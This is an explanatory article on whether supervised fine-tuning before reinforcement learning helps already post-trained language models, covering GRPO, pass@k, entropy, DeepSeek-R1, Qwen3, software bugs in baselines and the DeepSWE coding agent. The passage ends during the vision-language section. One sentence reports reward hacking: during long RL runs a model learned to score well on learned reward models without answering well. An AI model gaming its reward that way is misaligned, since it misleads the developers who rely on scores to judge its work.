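# Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning: whether it helps or harms models that are already heavily post-trained

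## The two training stages and the models in dispute

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are the two main ways developers train a language model after its initial, general training. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce responses supplied by a person or another program. In RL, the model generates its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers have usually run SFT first, an order they worked out on models that had only had the general training. Much RL now starts from released models whose developers have already put them through several rounds of both. Researchers disagree about whether another round of SFT before the new RL helps or harms these models.

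### Learning from given answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict each token in a very large body of text from the ones before it. NVIDIA pretrained its open model Nemotron 3 Nano on 25 trillion tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The Qwen Team at Alibaba used about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 family, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly. Given an exam question, it may continue with the answer or with more questions from the same exam.

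Everything after that is post-training. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a policy, the RL term for a rule that picks an action in each situation. The situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

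SFT takes prompts paired with finished responses and raises the probability of those responses. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, $x$ a prompt, $y$ the given response, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ the probability that the model assigns to the response's $t$-th token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the given response. A token to which the model already gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore corrects the model most strongly on the tokens it gave the lowest probability, whether or not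 they matter to the answer. Because the earlier tokens always come from the given response, the model is never trained in this stage to continue from its own mistakes.

### Learning from checked answers

RL does not use a given response. Training instead maximises the expected reward $r(x,y)$ over responses $y$ that the model itself samples, in the notation of *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A person, a learned model of human preferences or a simple program can supply the reward, and most of the recent argument concerns rewards supplied by programs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a typical recipe. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a reference answer, and for coding, it runs the submitted code against test cases. A second, equally weighted reward goes to responses that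 keep their reasoning inside designated tags. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because, in long runs, the model in training learned to score well on them without answering well.

DeepSeek, NVIDIA and the Qwen Team all used an RL method with the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the model samples a group of responses, and the method compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

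$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, and $G$ is the size of the group. Training makes every token of a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. With six successes out of eight, each correct response gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. A response with the rarer outcome always has the larger advantage in absolute value. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal.

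DeepSeek's version adds two restraints to this. The first limits how much a single update can gain from changing a response's probability. The second penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

SFT and RL are more similar than their descriptions suggest. Jiang and colleagues rewrite the SFT update as an RL update that rewards only an exact match with the given response, with a reward equal to one divided by the model's probability of producing that response. The two still differ widely in practice. RL makes below-average responses less likely as well as making good ones more likely. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, a set of answers for an online course on post-training, calls this a huge difference because plain SFT cannot learn from the model's own errors.

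### Two measurements

Accuracy on a single attempt is a poor guide to what RL could do with a model, because RL works on groups of attempts. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. The usual way to estimate it comes from Chen and colleagues in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Draw $n$ samples for a prompt, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

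$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct response, and the result of the formula is averaged over the test prompts. In the group above, with two successes in eight, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The shortcut of substituting the observed success rate for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 0.68 here, and Chen and colleagues showed that it is too low on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds two conditions for trusting the estimator: the samples must be independent draws from the model, and $n$ should be reasonably large relative to $k$. The eight samples used here for illustration are too few to measure pass@4.

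The other quantity is policy entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. After a given stretch of text $s$ it is

$$H(s) = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid s)$$

with the sum running over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and researchers usually average it over the positions in sampled responses. A model split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 at that point; a model that puts 99% on one of them has 0.06. When entropy is low nearly everywhere, eight samples come out as eight near-copies, and RL has little variety to choose from. Jiang and colleagues describe a line of methods whose purpose is to stop entropy from collapsing during RL, and the Qwen Team kept it steady or slowly rising when it trained Qwen3 on reasoning problems.

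### Where the order came from

Training by imitation and then by reward became standard with InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors and began with SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those rankings. Finally, they ran RL against the reward model on 31,000 prompts, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that needs a second network to estimate future reward.

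Besides preceding RL in this scheme, the SFT model supplied most of the outputs that the contractors ranked, provided the starting network for the reward model, and served as the reference from which RL penalised any drift. Without it, the contractors would have had few outputs worth ranking, because GPT-3 had learned to continue web text and often did not follow instructions at all. Evaluators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time.

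In January 2025 DeepSeek tested whether the imitation stage was necessary by training two models from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. For R1-Zero, it skipped SFT and ran GRPO with rule-based rewards, on the hypothesis that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model explored. The only guidance was a short prompt template that put reasoning before the answer. During training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew longer and included checking and backtracking that the model had not learned from SFT demonstrations. They were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-argument.

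For the second model, R1, DeepSeek added a small SFT stage before RL. It used thousands of examples, mostly from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's solutions, kept the correct and readable ones, and had human annotators and another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite them in a conversational first-person style. More training stages followed, including a later round of SFT. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that this round used about 600,000 reasoning samples, drawn from the RL checkpoint and filtered for correctness, and 200,000 samples of other kinds. DeepSeek published scores for the intermediate checkpoints, shown here for AIME and for IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

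| Checkpoint | Most recent training stage | AIME 2024 (%) | IF-Eval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only, no SFT | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| R1-Dev1 | Small imitation stage | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| R1-Dev2 | RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| R1-Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 83.3 |

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples brought the base model most of the way to R1-Zero's mathematics score and far above R1-Zero on following instructions. After its first round of RL, R1 was still about four points behind R1-Zero on AIME. That gap cannot be attributed to fine-tuning alone, because DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for staying in one language, and its own tests showed that this reward slightly lowers performance. Every model in the table also started from a base model, so the table does not show what a few thousand examples would do to a model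 that had already been through a pipeline like R1's.

DeepSeek called the small imitation stage "cold start", and the name has caused confusion because later texts use it for different things. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses it for RL that starts from little supervised data. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* uses it for the unstable early phase of RL, which the imitation data are meant to stabilize. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to R1-Zero, the model with no imitation stage, which reverses DeepSeek's meaning. Accounts of the stage's purpose also vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists format and training stability, whereas DeepSeek calls the motive "primarily product-driven" because users liked reasoning that read naturally.

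Researchers have since applied the label "cold start" to models that had already been post-trained. *R3S* (2026), a study of multilingual reasoning, used a "cold-start stage" before RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, meaning that DeepSeek had trained it on R1's outputs. Warm start is a plainer term for any stage of SFT run just before RL. Direct RL begins on the given checkpoint with no new SFT, and the same study used it for two small Qwen3 models that could already write well enough in the target languages. The warm-start responses in that study came from Qwen3-8B, a different model from the one in training, so this was off-model SFT. The model that writes the responses is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student.

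### What a heavily post-trained model already has

Qwen3-32B is a good specimen of the models in dispute. The Qwen Team took its base model through four stages of post-training:

1. SFT on long worked solutions, which an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, had written. The team deliberately kept this stage short.
2. RL with GRPO on 3,995 problems with checkable answers.
3. More SFT, to combine a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, with a mode that answers at once.
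4. RL on more than 20 kinds of general task, including instruction following, formatting and tool use.

The third stage is SFT on a model that has already been through RL. The team took the thinking examples from the stage-two model itself, so that the extra SFT would not damage what the model had learned through RL.

The Qwen Team trained the Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters by distillation instead of the four stages. It trained them first on responses from the larger models and then by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a response and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) makes the same distinction between the two groups and uses Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in its experiments. Such models have already been trained to reason, mostly by learning from a teacher.

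Qwen3-4B is already post-trained, though it could be mistaken for a base model because its name has no suffix. Qwen's model card gives its training stage as "Pretraining & Post-training", while the card for Qwen3-4B-Base gives only "Pretraining". Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release from August 2025, is also post-trained, but it supports only the immediate-answer mode and writes no separate block of reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 4B 2507 Instruct Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* now lists Qwen3.5 4B as that model's successor.

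A released checkpoint may already have had extensive imitation training. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano, for example, on more than 18 million SFT samples, with responses from several other developers' models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-R1-0528. NVIDIA then used RL with checked rewards, sampling 16 responses per prompt, followed by RL from a learned model of human preferences and another round of RL with checked rewards. Newer recipes are even longer. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds on-policy distillation from several specialist teachers, and Lambert describes "a shocking number of stages" in industry.

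Unlike a base model, a checkpoint like these has learned a format for separating the user's turn from its own, marking off reasoning from the answer, and calling tools. It has also learned a way of reasoning that RL selected for producing right answers. In the Qwen3 family's largest model, 170 steps of RL raised the AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1. It has usually learned to refuse unsafe requests as well. NVIDIA's SFT data paired unsafe prompts with suitable ways of declining, such as pointing to a helpline when a prompt concerned self-harm, and a safety classifier filtered the responses. A warm start installs these habits in a base model, but in a finished model new SFT can only reinforce, alter or overwrite the habits already there.

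The two starting points are less distinct than their labels suggest, mainly because base models have changed. NVIDIA mixed synthetic SFT-style data into Nemotron 3 Nano's pretraining. DeepSeek used only web pages and e-books for DeepSeek-V3-Base, but found that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Lambert considers SFT and the last part of pretraining "almost indistinguishable in some ways", since both instill the first reasoning habits. An experiment that starts from a 2025 base model therefore provides less evidence about raw text predictors than InstructGPT did, and it still provides little evidence about a checkpoint already trained on millions of SFT samples and through several rounds of RL.

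### The three positions

Zhao and colleagues sort post-training methods by who wrote the text that the model learns from, and the same distinction separates the three positions in this dispute. The imitation-first position is that even a heavily post-trained model should get a warm start, usually on a stronger teacher's responses, so that RL has good behaviour to select from. The direct-RL position is that the model already has what a warm start would provide, so RL should begin from the existing checkpoint. The on-policy position is that extra training before or alongside RL can help, provided it uses on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model in training. The developer can filter these responses for correctness or have a teacher score them token by token.

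## The case for imitation first

Advocates of a warm start point out that GRPO gets no signal from a group of responses that all fail, so a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before RL can improve it. If RL samples eight responses per prompt and the model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups contain no correct response, and the compute used on them is wasted. At a success rate of 30%, only about 6% of groups fail completely. SFT on a stronger model's solutions can raise the success rate before RL starts by showing the student ways of reasoning it would almost never produce by chance. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) raises the more general concern that RL on a model's own samples mostly amplifies what the model could already do.

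The starkest example comes from *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025). RL alone raised the score of Llama3.2-3B, a small base model from Meta, from 2.1% to 3.0% on the paper's mathematics problems. Fine-tuning the same base model on 889,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 raised its score to 67.7%, and RL then raised it to 70.4%.

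The other half of the case is that SFT takes less compute than RL. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) use a standard approximation, in which training a model with $N$ parameters on a response of $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. RL must also generate the response, which adds $2ND$, and it does this for eight responses per prompt, so a prompt takes $64ND$ in RL and $6ND$ in SFT. With responses of equal length, RL uses almost eleven times as much compute per prompt. Neither figure includes the compute the teacher used to write its solutions, which researchers often get free from public datasets.

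### Methods that mix the two stages

From April 2025, several groups accepted the argument about rare successes but rejected the separate SFT stage. They proposed using the teacher's solutions during RL instead.

Yan and colleagues' method, LUFFY, builds each group from seven of the student's own responses and one solution by DeepSeek-R1. If all seven of the student's attempts fail, the teacher's solution has a reward of 1 in a group whose mean is 0.125, so training pulls the student towards it. If all seven succeed, every reward equals the mean and the teacher's solution has no effect. Policy entropy collapsed in a plain version of this scheme, which weighted each of the teacher's tokens by the probability $p$ that the student already gave it. The student therefore mainly reinforced tokens it would have written anyway. LUFFY replaces that weight with $p/(p+0.1)$, which multiplies the pull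 towards a token at probability 0.01 by about eight and cuts the pull towards a token at 0.5 by almost three quarters.

ReLIFT, the method in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025), alternates between RL and SFT. It sets aside the questions that the student finds hardest during RL, obtains worked solutions to them, and runs a step of SFT whenever it has enough for a batch. *SRFT* (2025) combines the SFT and RL losses in a single stage and uses policy entropy to balance them. It reports an average of 59.1% on five mathematics benchmarks and more efficient training than SFT followed by RL.

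These methods all did well against the ordinary two-stage pipeline in their developers' own tests, mostly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics. If those comparisons were right, a separate warm start would be a poor way to use a teacher's solutions, even for a base model.

### Two bugs in the baselines

Limozin and colleagues found that faulty software had weakened the SFT baselines in several of these papers.

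The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. A GPU often cannot hold a whole training batch, so the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients (the changes to the model computed from each micro-batch), and updates the model once from the total. To save more GPU memory, DeepSpeed can run that update on the main processor, which requires copying the gradients there. From September 2024, it copied them only after the first micro-batch. The GPU still added up the later gradients correctly, but the update did not use them. With four micro-batches to a batch, three quarters of the examples would have had no influence on the model, and users got no warning. The bug affected several popular fine-tuning tools that rely on DeepSpeed, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory.

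A smaller bug in OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory affected how they averaged the SFT loss. The loss should be the mean over all response tokens in a batch, but the software took the mean within each mini-batch and then averaged those means. This gives tokens in mini-batches of short responses too much weight. If one mini-batch has 1,000 response tokens with a mean loss of 0.2 and another has 100 with a mean loss of 1.0, the correct average is 0.27. The software would compute 0.6, because each token in the shorter mini-batch counts ten times as much. This is harmless in pretraining, where every mini-batch has the same number of tokens.

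To separate the effects, Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 46,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions that the mixed methods had used. They ran each configuration three times and averaged the scores over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam.

| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging bug fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4 |
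| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl, an independent implementation | 53.8 |

The agreement between the repaired software and verl is good evidence that the fixes are right. The error favoured the mixed methods because they were built in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, while several of their SFT baselines were trained with the affected tools. SRFT's baseline had a different problem, a larger batch and a learning rate ten times lower than the one used for LUFFY and ReLIFT. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced those settings, they got 48.3, against 53.8 with the usual ones. The stronger baseline reduces SRFT's advantage over SFT alone from 7.6 points to 2.1.

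They then ran 500 steps of GRPO from the correctly trained SFT checkpoints and compared the results with five mixed methods, including two not yet described. Prefix-RFT has the student continue from the opening of a teacher's solution. HPT switches to SFT on any prompt where all the student's attempts fail. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and five for Llama-3.1-8B. Both are base models.

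| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone, corrected | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT then RL, corrected | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 15.6 |

The training curves on Llama closely fit the argument about rare successes. After SFT, the model started RL with about 60% of its responses earning the reward and kept improving. LUFFY and ReLIFT began near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. Their teacher solutions provided some signal, but most responses in each group were the student's own failures. On Qwen, the SFT checkpoint started RL above 80%, a level neither LUFFY nor ReLIFT ever reached.

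Parts of the comparison are weaker than the headline result suggests. Most of the rivals' scores come from their own papers, and three of those on Llama used a different prompt format. Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and on Qwen their LUFFY run scored 46.3, almost four points below the published figure in the table. SRFT also kept its lead on three tests outside mathematics, averaging 62.5 against 59.9 for SFT then RL. On one of these tests, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, the model scored 24.6% after SFT alone, about what guessing would give, and 40.6% after RL. These problems don't seem large enough to support the claim that the mixed methods beat the two-stage pipeline on mathematics, because the gap on Llama is 22 points.

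Limozin and colleagues also tested a short version of SFT followed by RL, with 50 RL steps and a learning rate five times higher. It scored 55.6 on the six mathematics benchmarks, still ahead of every mixed method, and used an estimated 36.3 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> operations), compared with 66.5 for LUFFY and 87.6 for ReLIFT. The 500-step version scored 57.0, but by the same arithmetic it used about 144 exaFLOPs, more than either of those methods. SFT takes little compute per example, but it made up two thirds of the total in the short version, and its share is small only when a long RL run follows.

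### How much imitation before the switch

Ding and colleagues had reached the same ranking four months earlier with a different approach. They suspected that mixed methods looked good because the developers of those methods had run their comparisons on only about 46,000 teacher solutions, too few to show what SFT can do. Ding and colleagues' main experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model, and use up to 889,000 solutions.

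They split the final score into what SFT achieves and what RL can still add. As RL compute $x$ grows, they assume that the score follows an S-shaped curve:

$$P(x) = P_{\text{sft}} + \frac{A - P_{\text{sft}}}{1 + (x/C)^{-B}}$$

$P_{\text{sft}}$ is the score after SFT, $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches with unlimited RL compute, $C$ is the compute at which RL has delivered half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how sharply the curve rises. (The full version has an offset, which is zero in most of the paper's fits.) $A - P_{\text{sft}}$ is the room left for RL, which the paper calls plasticity. More SFT raises $P_{\text{sft}}$ but usually reduces plasticity, so the best time to switch to RL depends on their sum.

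Their test set has 2,157 problems, of which 1,317 come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Their scores are therefore much higher than those Limozin and colleagues report.

| Training from Qwen2.5-7B | Score | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY, the best mixed method | 72.7 | Fitted ceiling |
| Direct RL | 74.3 | Fitted ceiling |
| SFT alone | 76.9 | Reached |
| SFT then RL | 78.1 | Reached |
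| SFT then RL, improved RL settings | 84.0 | Fitted ceiling |

SFT alone beat the estimated limits of direct RL and of every mixed method. The 84.0 is an extrapolation, and no model in the study scored that high. The fits also carry some error. A separate fit puts the ceiling for direct RL at 72.0, the sum of a starting score of 46.7 and 25.3 points of plasticity. An error of that size would not change the ranking. RL training was sometimes fragile, though. Plain GRPO collapsed when it started from a heavily fine-tuned checkpoint, and Ding and colleagues needed a variant that skips prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect.

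To decide when to switch to RL, they recommend watching the loss on teacher solutions held out of training and continuing SFT until it is within 2% of its minimum. Going slightly past the minimum does little harm and occasionally helps, but once the loss has climbed 10% above it, RL has little room left to improve the model. They saw this on a set of 102,000 easy problems, where very long SFT lowered the final performance ceiling. Across datasets, the lowest loss a dataset allows had a correlation of −0.92 with the ceiling after RL. Larger datasets had higher ceilings, from about 77 with 1,000 examples to 79.7 with 102,000 and 84.0 with the full set. At a fixed 102,000 examples, harder problems worked better than easy ones.

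The evidence for training this long is weaker than the evidence for doing some SFT. To show the harm of switching early, Ding and colleagues cite a checkpoint with 69.8 exaFLOPs of SFT, which had a fitted ceiling of 80.7, against 84.0 at 698.4 exaFLOPs. But their results table also lists an even earlier checkpoint, at 34.9 exaFLOPs, with a ceiling of 82.5. That is 1.5 points below the best for a twentieth of the SFT compute, and the average error of their fits on held-out points is about 0.9. The measured scores, which don't depend on a fitted curve, also level off. On the larger base model Qwen2.5-14B, with 55,000 teacher solutions and 200 steps of RL, RL without SFT reached 74.5. Adding a short SFT stage of 32.7 exaFLOPs raised the final score to 78.8, and ten times as much SFT raised it only to 79.8.

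SFT on this scale is no longer the low-compute stage. At the best switching point it had used 698.4 exaFLOPs, almost 29 times what Limozin and colleagues used for SFT. The RL that followed needed only about 16 exaFLOPs to deliver half of its estimated gain.

### Whether a better start survives RL

A long RL run might erase the advantage of a better SFT stage. Liu, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tested this in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets of DeepSeek-R1 solutions to mathematics and coding problems, ranging from 36,000 examples to 2.2 million. Scores rose with each increase in dataset size, and new problems helped more than additional solutions to the same problems. They then ran the same mathematics RL from a weaker and a stronger SFT checkpoint. The stronger one finished ahead on AIME 2024, but its lead shrank from 6.6 points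 to 1.6.

RL made up most of the difference on that test. A second comparison is less clear-cut. NVIDIA's previous model started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the same base model on R1's outputs. NVIDIA's previous and newer models both went through the same full RL recipe on the same data.

| Test | Starting checkpoint | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
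| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek's SFT | 55.5 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2024 | NVIDIA's SFT | 62.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2025 | DeepSeek's SFT | 39.0 | 53.6 |
| AIME 2025 | NVIDIA's SFT | 48.4 | 64.8 |

The advantage from better SFT fell from 6.5 points to 3.6 on the 2024 AIME problems and grew from 9.4 to 11.2 on the 2025 problems. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so neither change means much by itself. Liu and colleagues conclude that stronger SFT gives stronger results after RL, provided the RL is well tuned, and their tables support that.

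The tuning they mean is mainly of the sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the model's token probabilities when it generates responses. At a temperature of 0.6, their SFT model's entropy was only about 0.15, its samples varied little, and one stage of RL raised its AIME 2024 score from 62.0 to 64.6. At 0.85, the entropy started near 0.26 and the score rose to 67.6. At 1.0, too many responses failed early on, and the score rose only to 65.3. They suggest choosing a temperature that keeps entropy around 0.3. Someone who ran RL at the wrong temperature after SFT could easily blame the SFT for the disappointing result.

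### Base models and finished models

Almost all of this evidence comes from base models, so it may not apply to models that are already heavily post-trained. Limozin and colleagues used two base models, and Ding and colleagues used only base models. A warm start gives a base model its first training on long worked reasoning. Qwen3-32B already had such training in the first of its four post-training stages.

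Ding and colleagues found that heavy SFT on mathematics also improved Qwen2.5-7B outside mathematics, by about 30 points on the graduate-level science questions, whereas earlier studies had found that intensive SFT damages general ability. They attribute the difference to those studies having started from instruction-tuned models. They did not test this explanation, but if they are right, the strongest results for imitation first depend on starting from a model that has not been instruction-tuned, a condition that released checkpoints do not meet.

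Limozin and colleagues also leave out the most relevant comparison, a run of RL without a teacher. They compare SFT then RL with methods that use the same teacher solutions in another way. Their result concerns when to use a teacher's solutions, whereas advocates of direct RL would not use them at all. Yan and colleagues also tested LUFFY on Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, a post-trained model, but Limozin and colleagues did not repeat that experiment with a corrected baseline. Ding and colleagues include direct RL, but only from base models.

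NVIDIA's two AceReason models come closest to the situation in dispute. For the first, NVIDIA applied RL to DeepSeek's distilled checkpoint, which was already a released reasoning model, and the checkpoint gained 13.5 points on AIME 2024 with no new SFT. For the second, NVIDIA went back to the base model, replaced DeepSeek's SFT with its own, and got better results. This is a good reason to prefer better SFT data when building a model from the start, but it doesn't show what would have happened if NVIDIA had added its SFT on top of DeepSeek's, which is what a warm start on a finished model involves.

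The finding about the bugs also applies to models that are already post-trained, because DeepSpeed handles gradients the same way whatever checkpoint it loads. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with an affected version and the same memory-saving option lost the same gradients. If the model's scores fell after SFT, a broken training run could be the cause, though the fall could look like an inherent harm of imitation. Before accepting a report that SFT damaged a strong model, it is worth checking which software the researchers used, whether a second implementation gives the same result, and how many learning rates they tried. The learning rate may matter even more for a finished model. The higher rate that helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B absorb a new way of reasoning could do more damage where there are good habits to overwrite, but none of these experiments tested that. Finding a bug in one set of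 baselines also doesn't show that correct SFT would have helped in another.

The sizes of the gains do not carry over to heavily post-trained models, because they depend on how rarely the starting model succeeds, and post-training has already raised the success rate on common kinds of mathematics and code. On Qwen2.5-14B, making a short SFT stage ten times as large added only one point after RL. A checkpoint already trained on millions of SFT examples would probably also gain little from more SFT on familiar tasks, and a high score after SFT does not guarantee a high score after RL. The argument from rare successes still applies where a post-trained model fails nearly every time, for example on a tool it has never used or on problems well beyond its training.

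## The case for going straight to reinforcement learning

Few heavily post-trained models fail nearly every time on the tasks developers choose for RL. If a model succeeds on 23% of its attempts and all the tasks are equally hard, only about 12% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct response, so GRPO can learn from most groups without a teacher. Advocates of direct RL also argue that SFT beforehand can do harm. It makes the teacher's responses more likely even when they are no better than the student's own, and may replace habits that earlier RL reinforced because they led to right answers.

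In *VideoAuto-R1*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) list three uses for SFT: teaching an output format, teaching a way of reasoning, and adding knowledge. They argue that SFT can do little to improve a modern model's formatting or knowledge. The remaining use is teaching reasoning, but good demonstrations of reasoning are expensive to collect and often noisy.

Meta came to a milder version of this view while building Llama 4. *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025), as quoted on the reference page *llama 4*, reports as one lesson that SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, "can over-constrain the model", leaving RL less room to explore. Meta switched to "lightweight" SFT, then RL, then lightweight DPO. This is a developer's account of its own experience and gives no scores, and Meta shortened the SFT stage without removing it. Meta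 was also training its own pretrained models, which still had to learn to follow instructions.

### A coding agent trained by RL alone

*DeepSWE* (2025), by Together AI and the Agentica team, substantially improved a post-trained model without demonstrations of the task. The developers started from Qwen3-32B, which the Qwen Team had already trained with two rounds of SFT and two of RL, and trained it to repair real software projects. The model could run shell commands, search and edit files, and submit its work. A submission earned a reward of 1 if it passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The 4,500 training tasks came from projects that don't appear in the final test. Training took six days on 64 H100 GPUs, or about 9,200 GPU-hours.

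After 200 steps, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests with tests attached, rose from 23% to 42.2%. Four other models of the same size, whose developers relied on SFT from stronger teachers, scored between 34.4% and 40.2%. Three of those four ran in different agent software from DeepSWE's, which also affects the score. The smaller Devstral-Small scored higher than all five, at 46.6%. Together AI gives examples of the trained model thinking through edge cases and looking for a project's existing tests before submitting a change, though it had no demonstrations to copy.

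RL seems to have built on the reasoning ability that Qwen3-32B already had. The model improved only a little when the developers ran RL in its immediate-answer mode. They suggest that it may be too small to do well in that mode, but the result also fits the view that direct RL works by extending what a model learned in earlier post-training.

Together AI also tried a warm start. It fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on traces (records of an agent's steps through a task) from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, with and without the written thinking, and ran RL on the four resulting models. None of them improved in 100 iterations.

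This result supports only a limited conclusion. The four models started RL only slightly below SWE-Agent-LM-32B, which scored 40.2%. So SFT had already brought them close to the level that direct RL reached after 200 steps, probably with much less compute. Improving from about 40% is also harder than improving from 23%, because the remaining tasks are harder. Together AI lists the attempt among experiments that did not work, gives no scores for it, and warns that it may not count as a negative finding.

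The post also doesn't report the four models' policy entropy, which can greatly affect how much a model gains from RL. In NVIDIA's AceReason experiments, raising the sampling temperature more than doubled the SFT model's gain from a stage of RL. The Claude-trained models may have stalled because SFT had narrowed their responses, as advocates of direct RL would expect, but changing the temperature might have fixed this. Later coding agents trained with SFT alone also did better when the traces came from teachers other than Claude.

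### Imitated reasoning in vision-language models

Most reports of outright damage involve vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, on reasoning traces from the earlier Video-R1 project. They compared RL from that checkpoint with RL from the original model. The VideoMME and MVBench benchmarks mainly test perception, while VideoMMMU requires more reasoning.

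| Training from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | VideoMME (%) | MVBench (%) | VideoMMMU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| Direct RL | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |
| SFT then RL | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |

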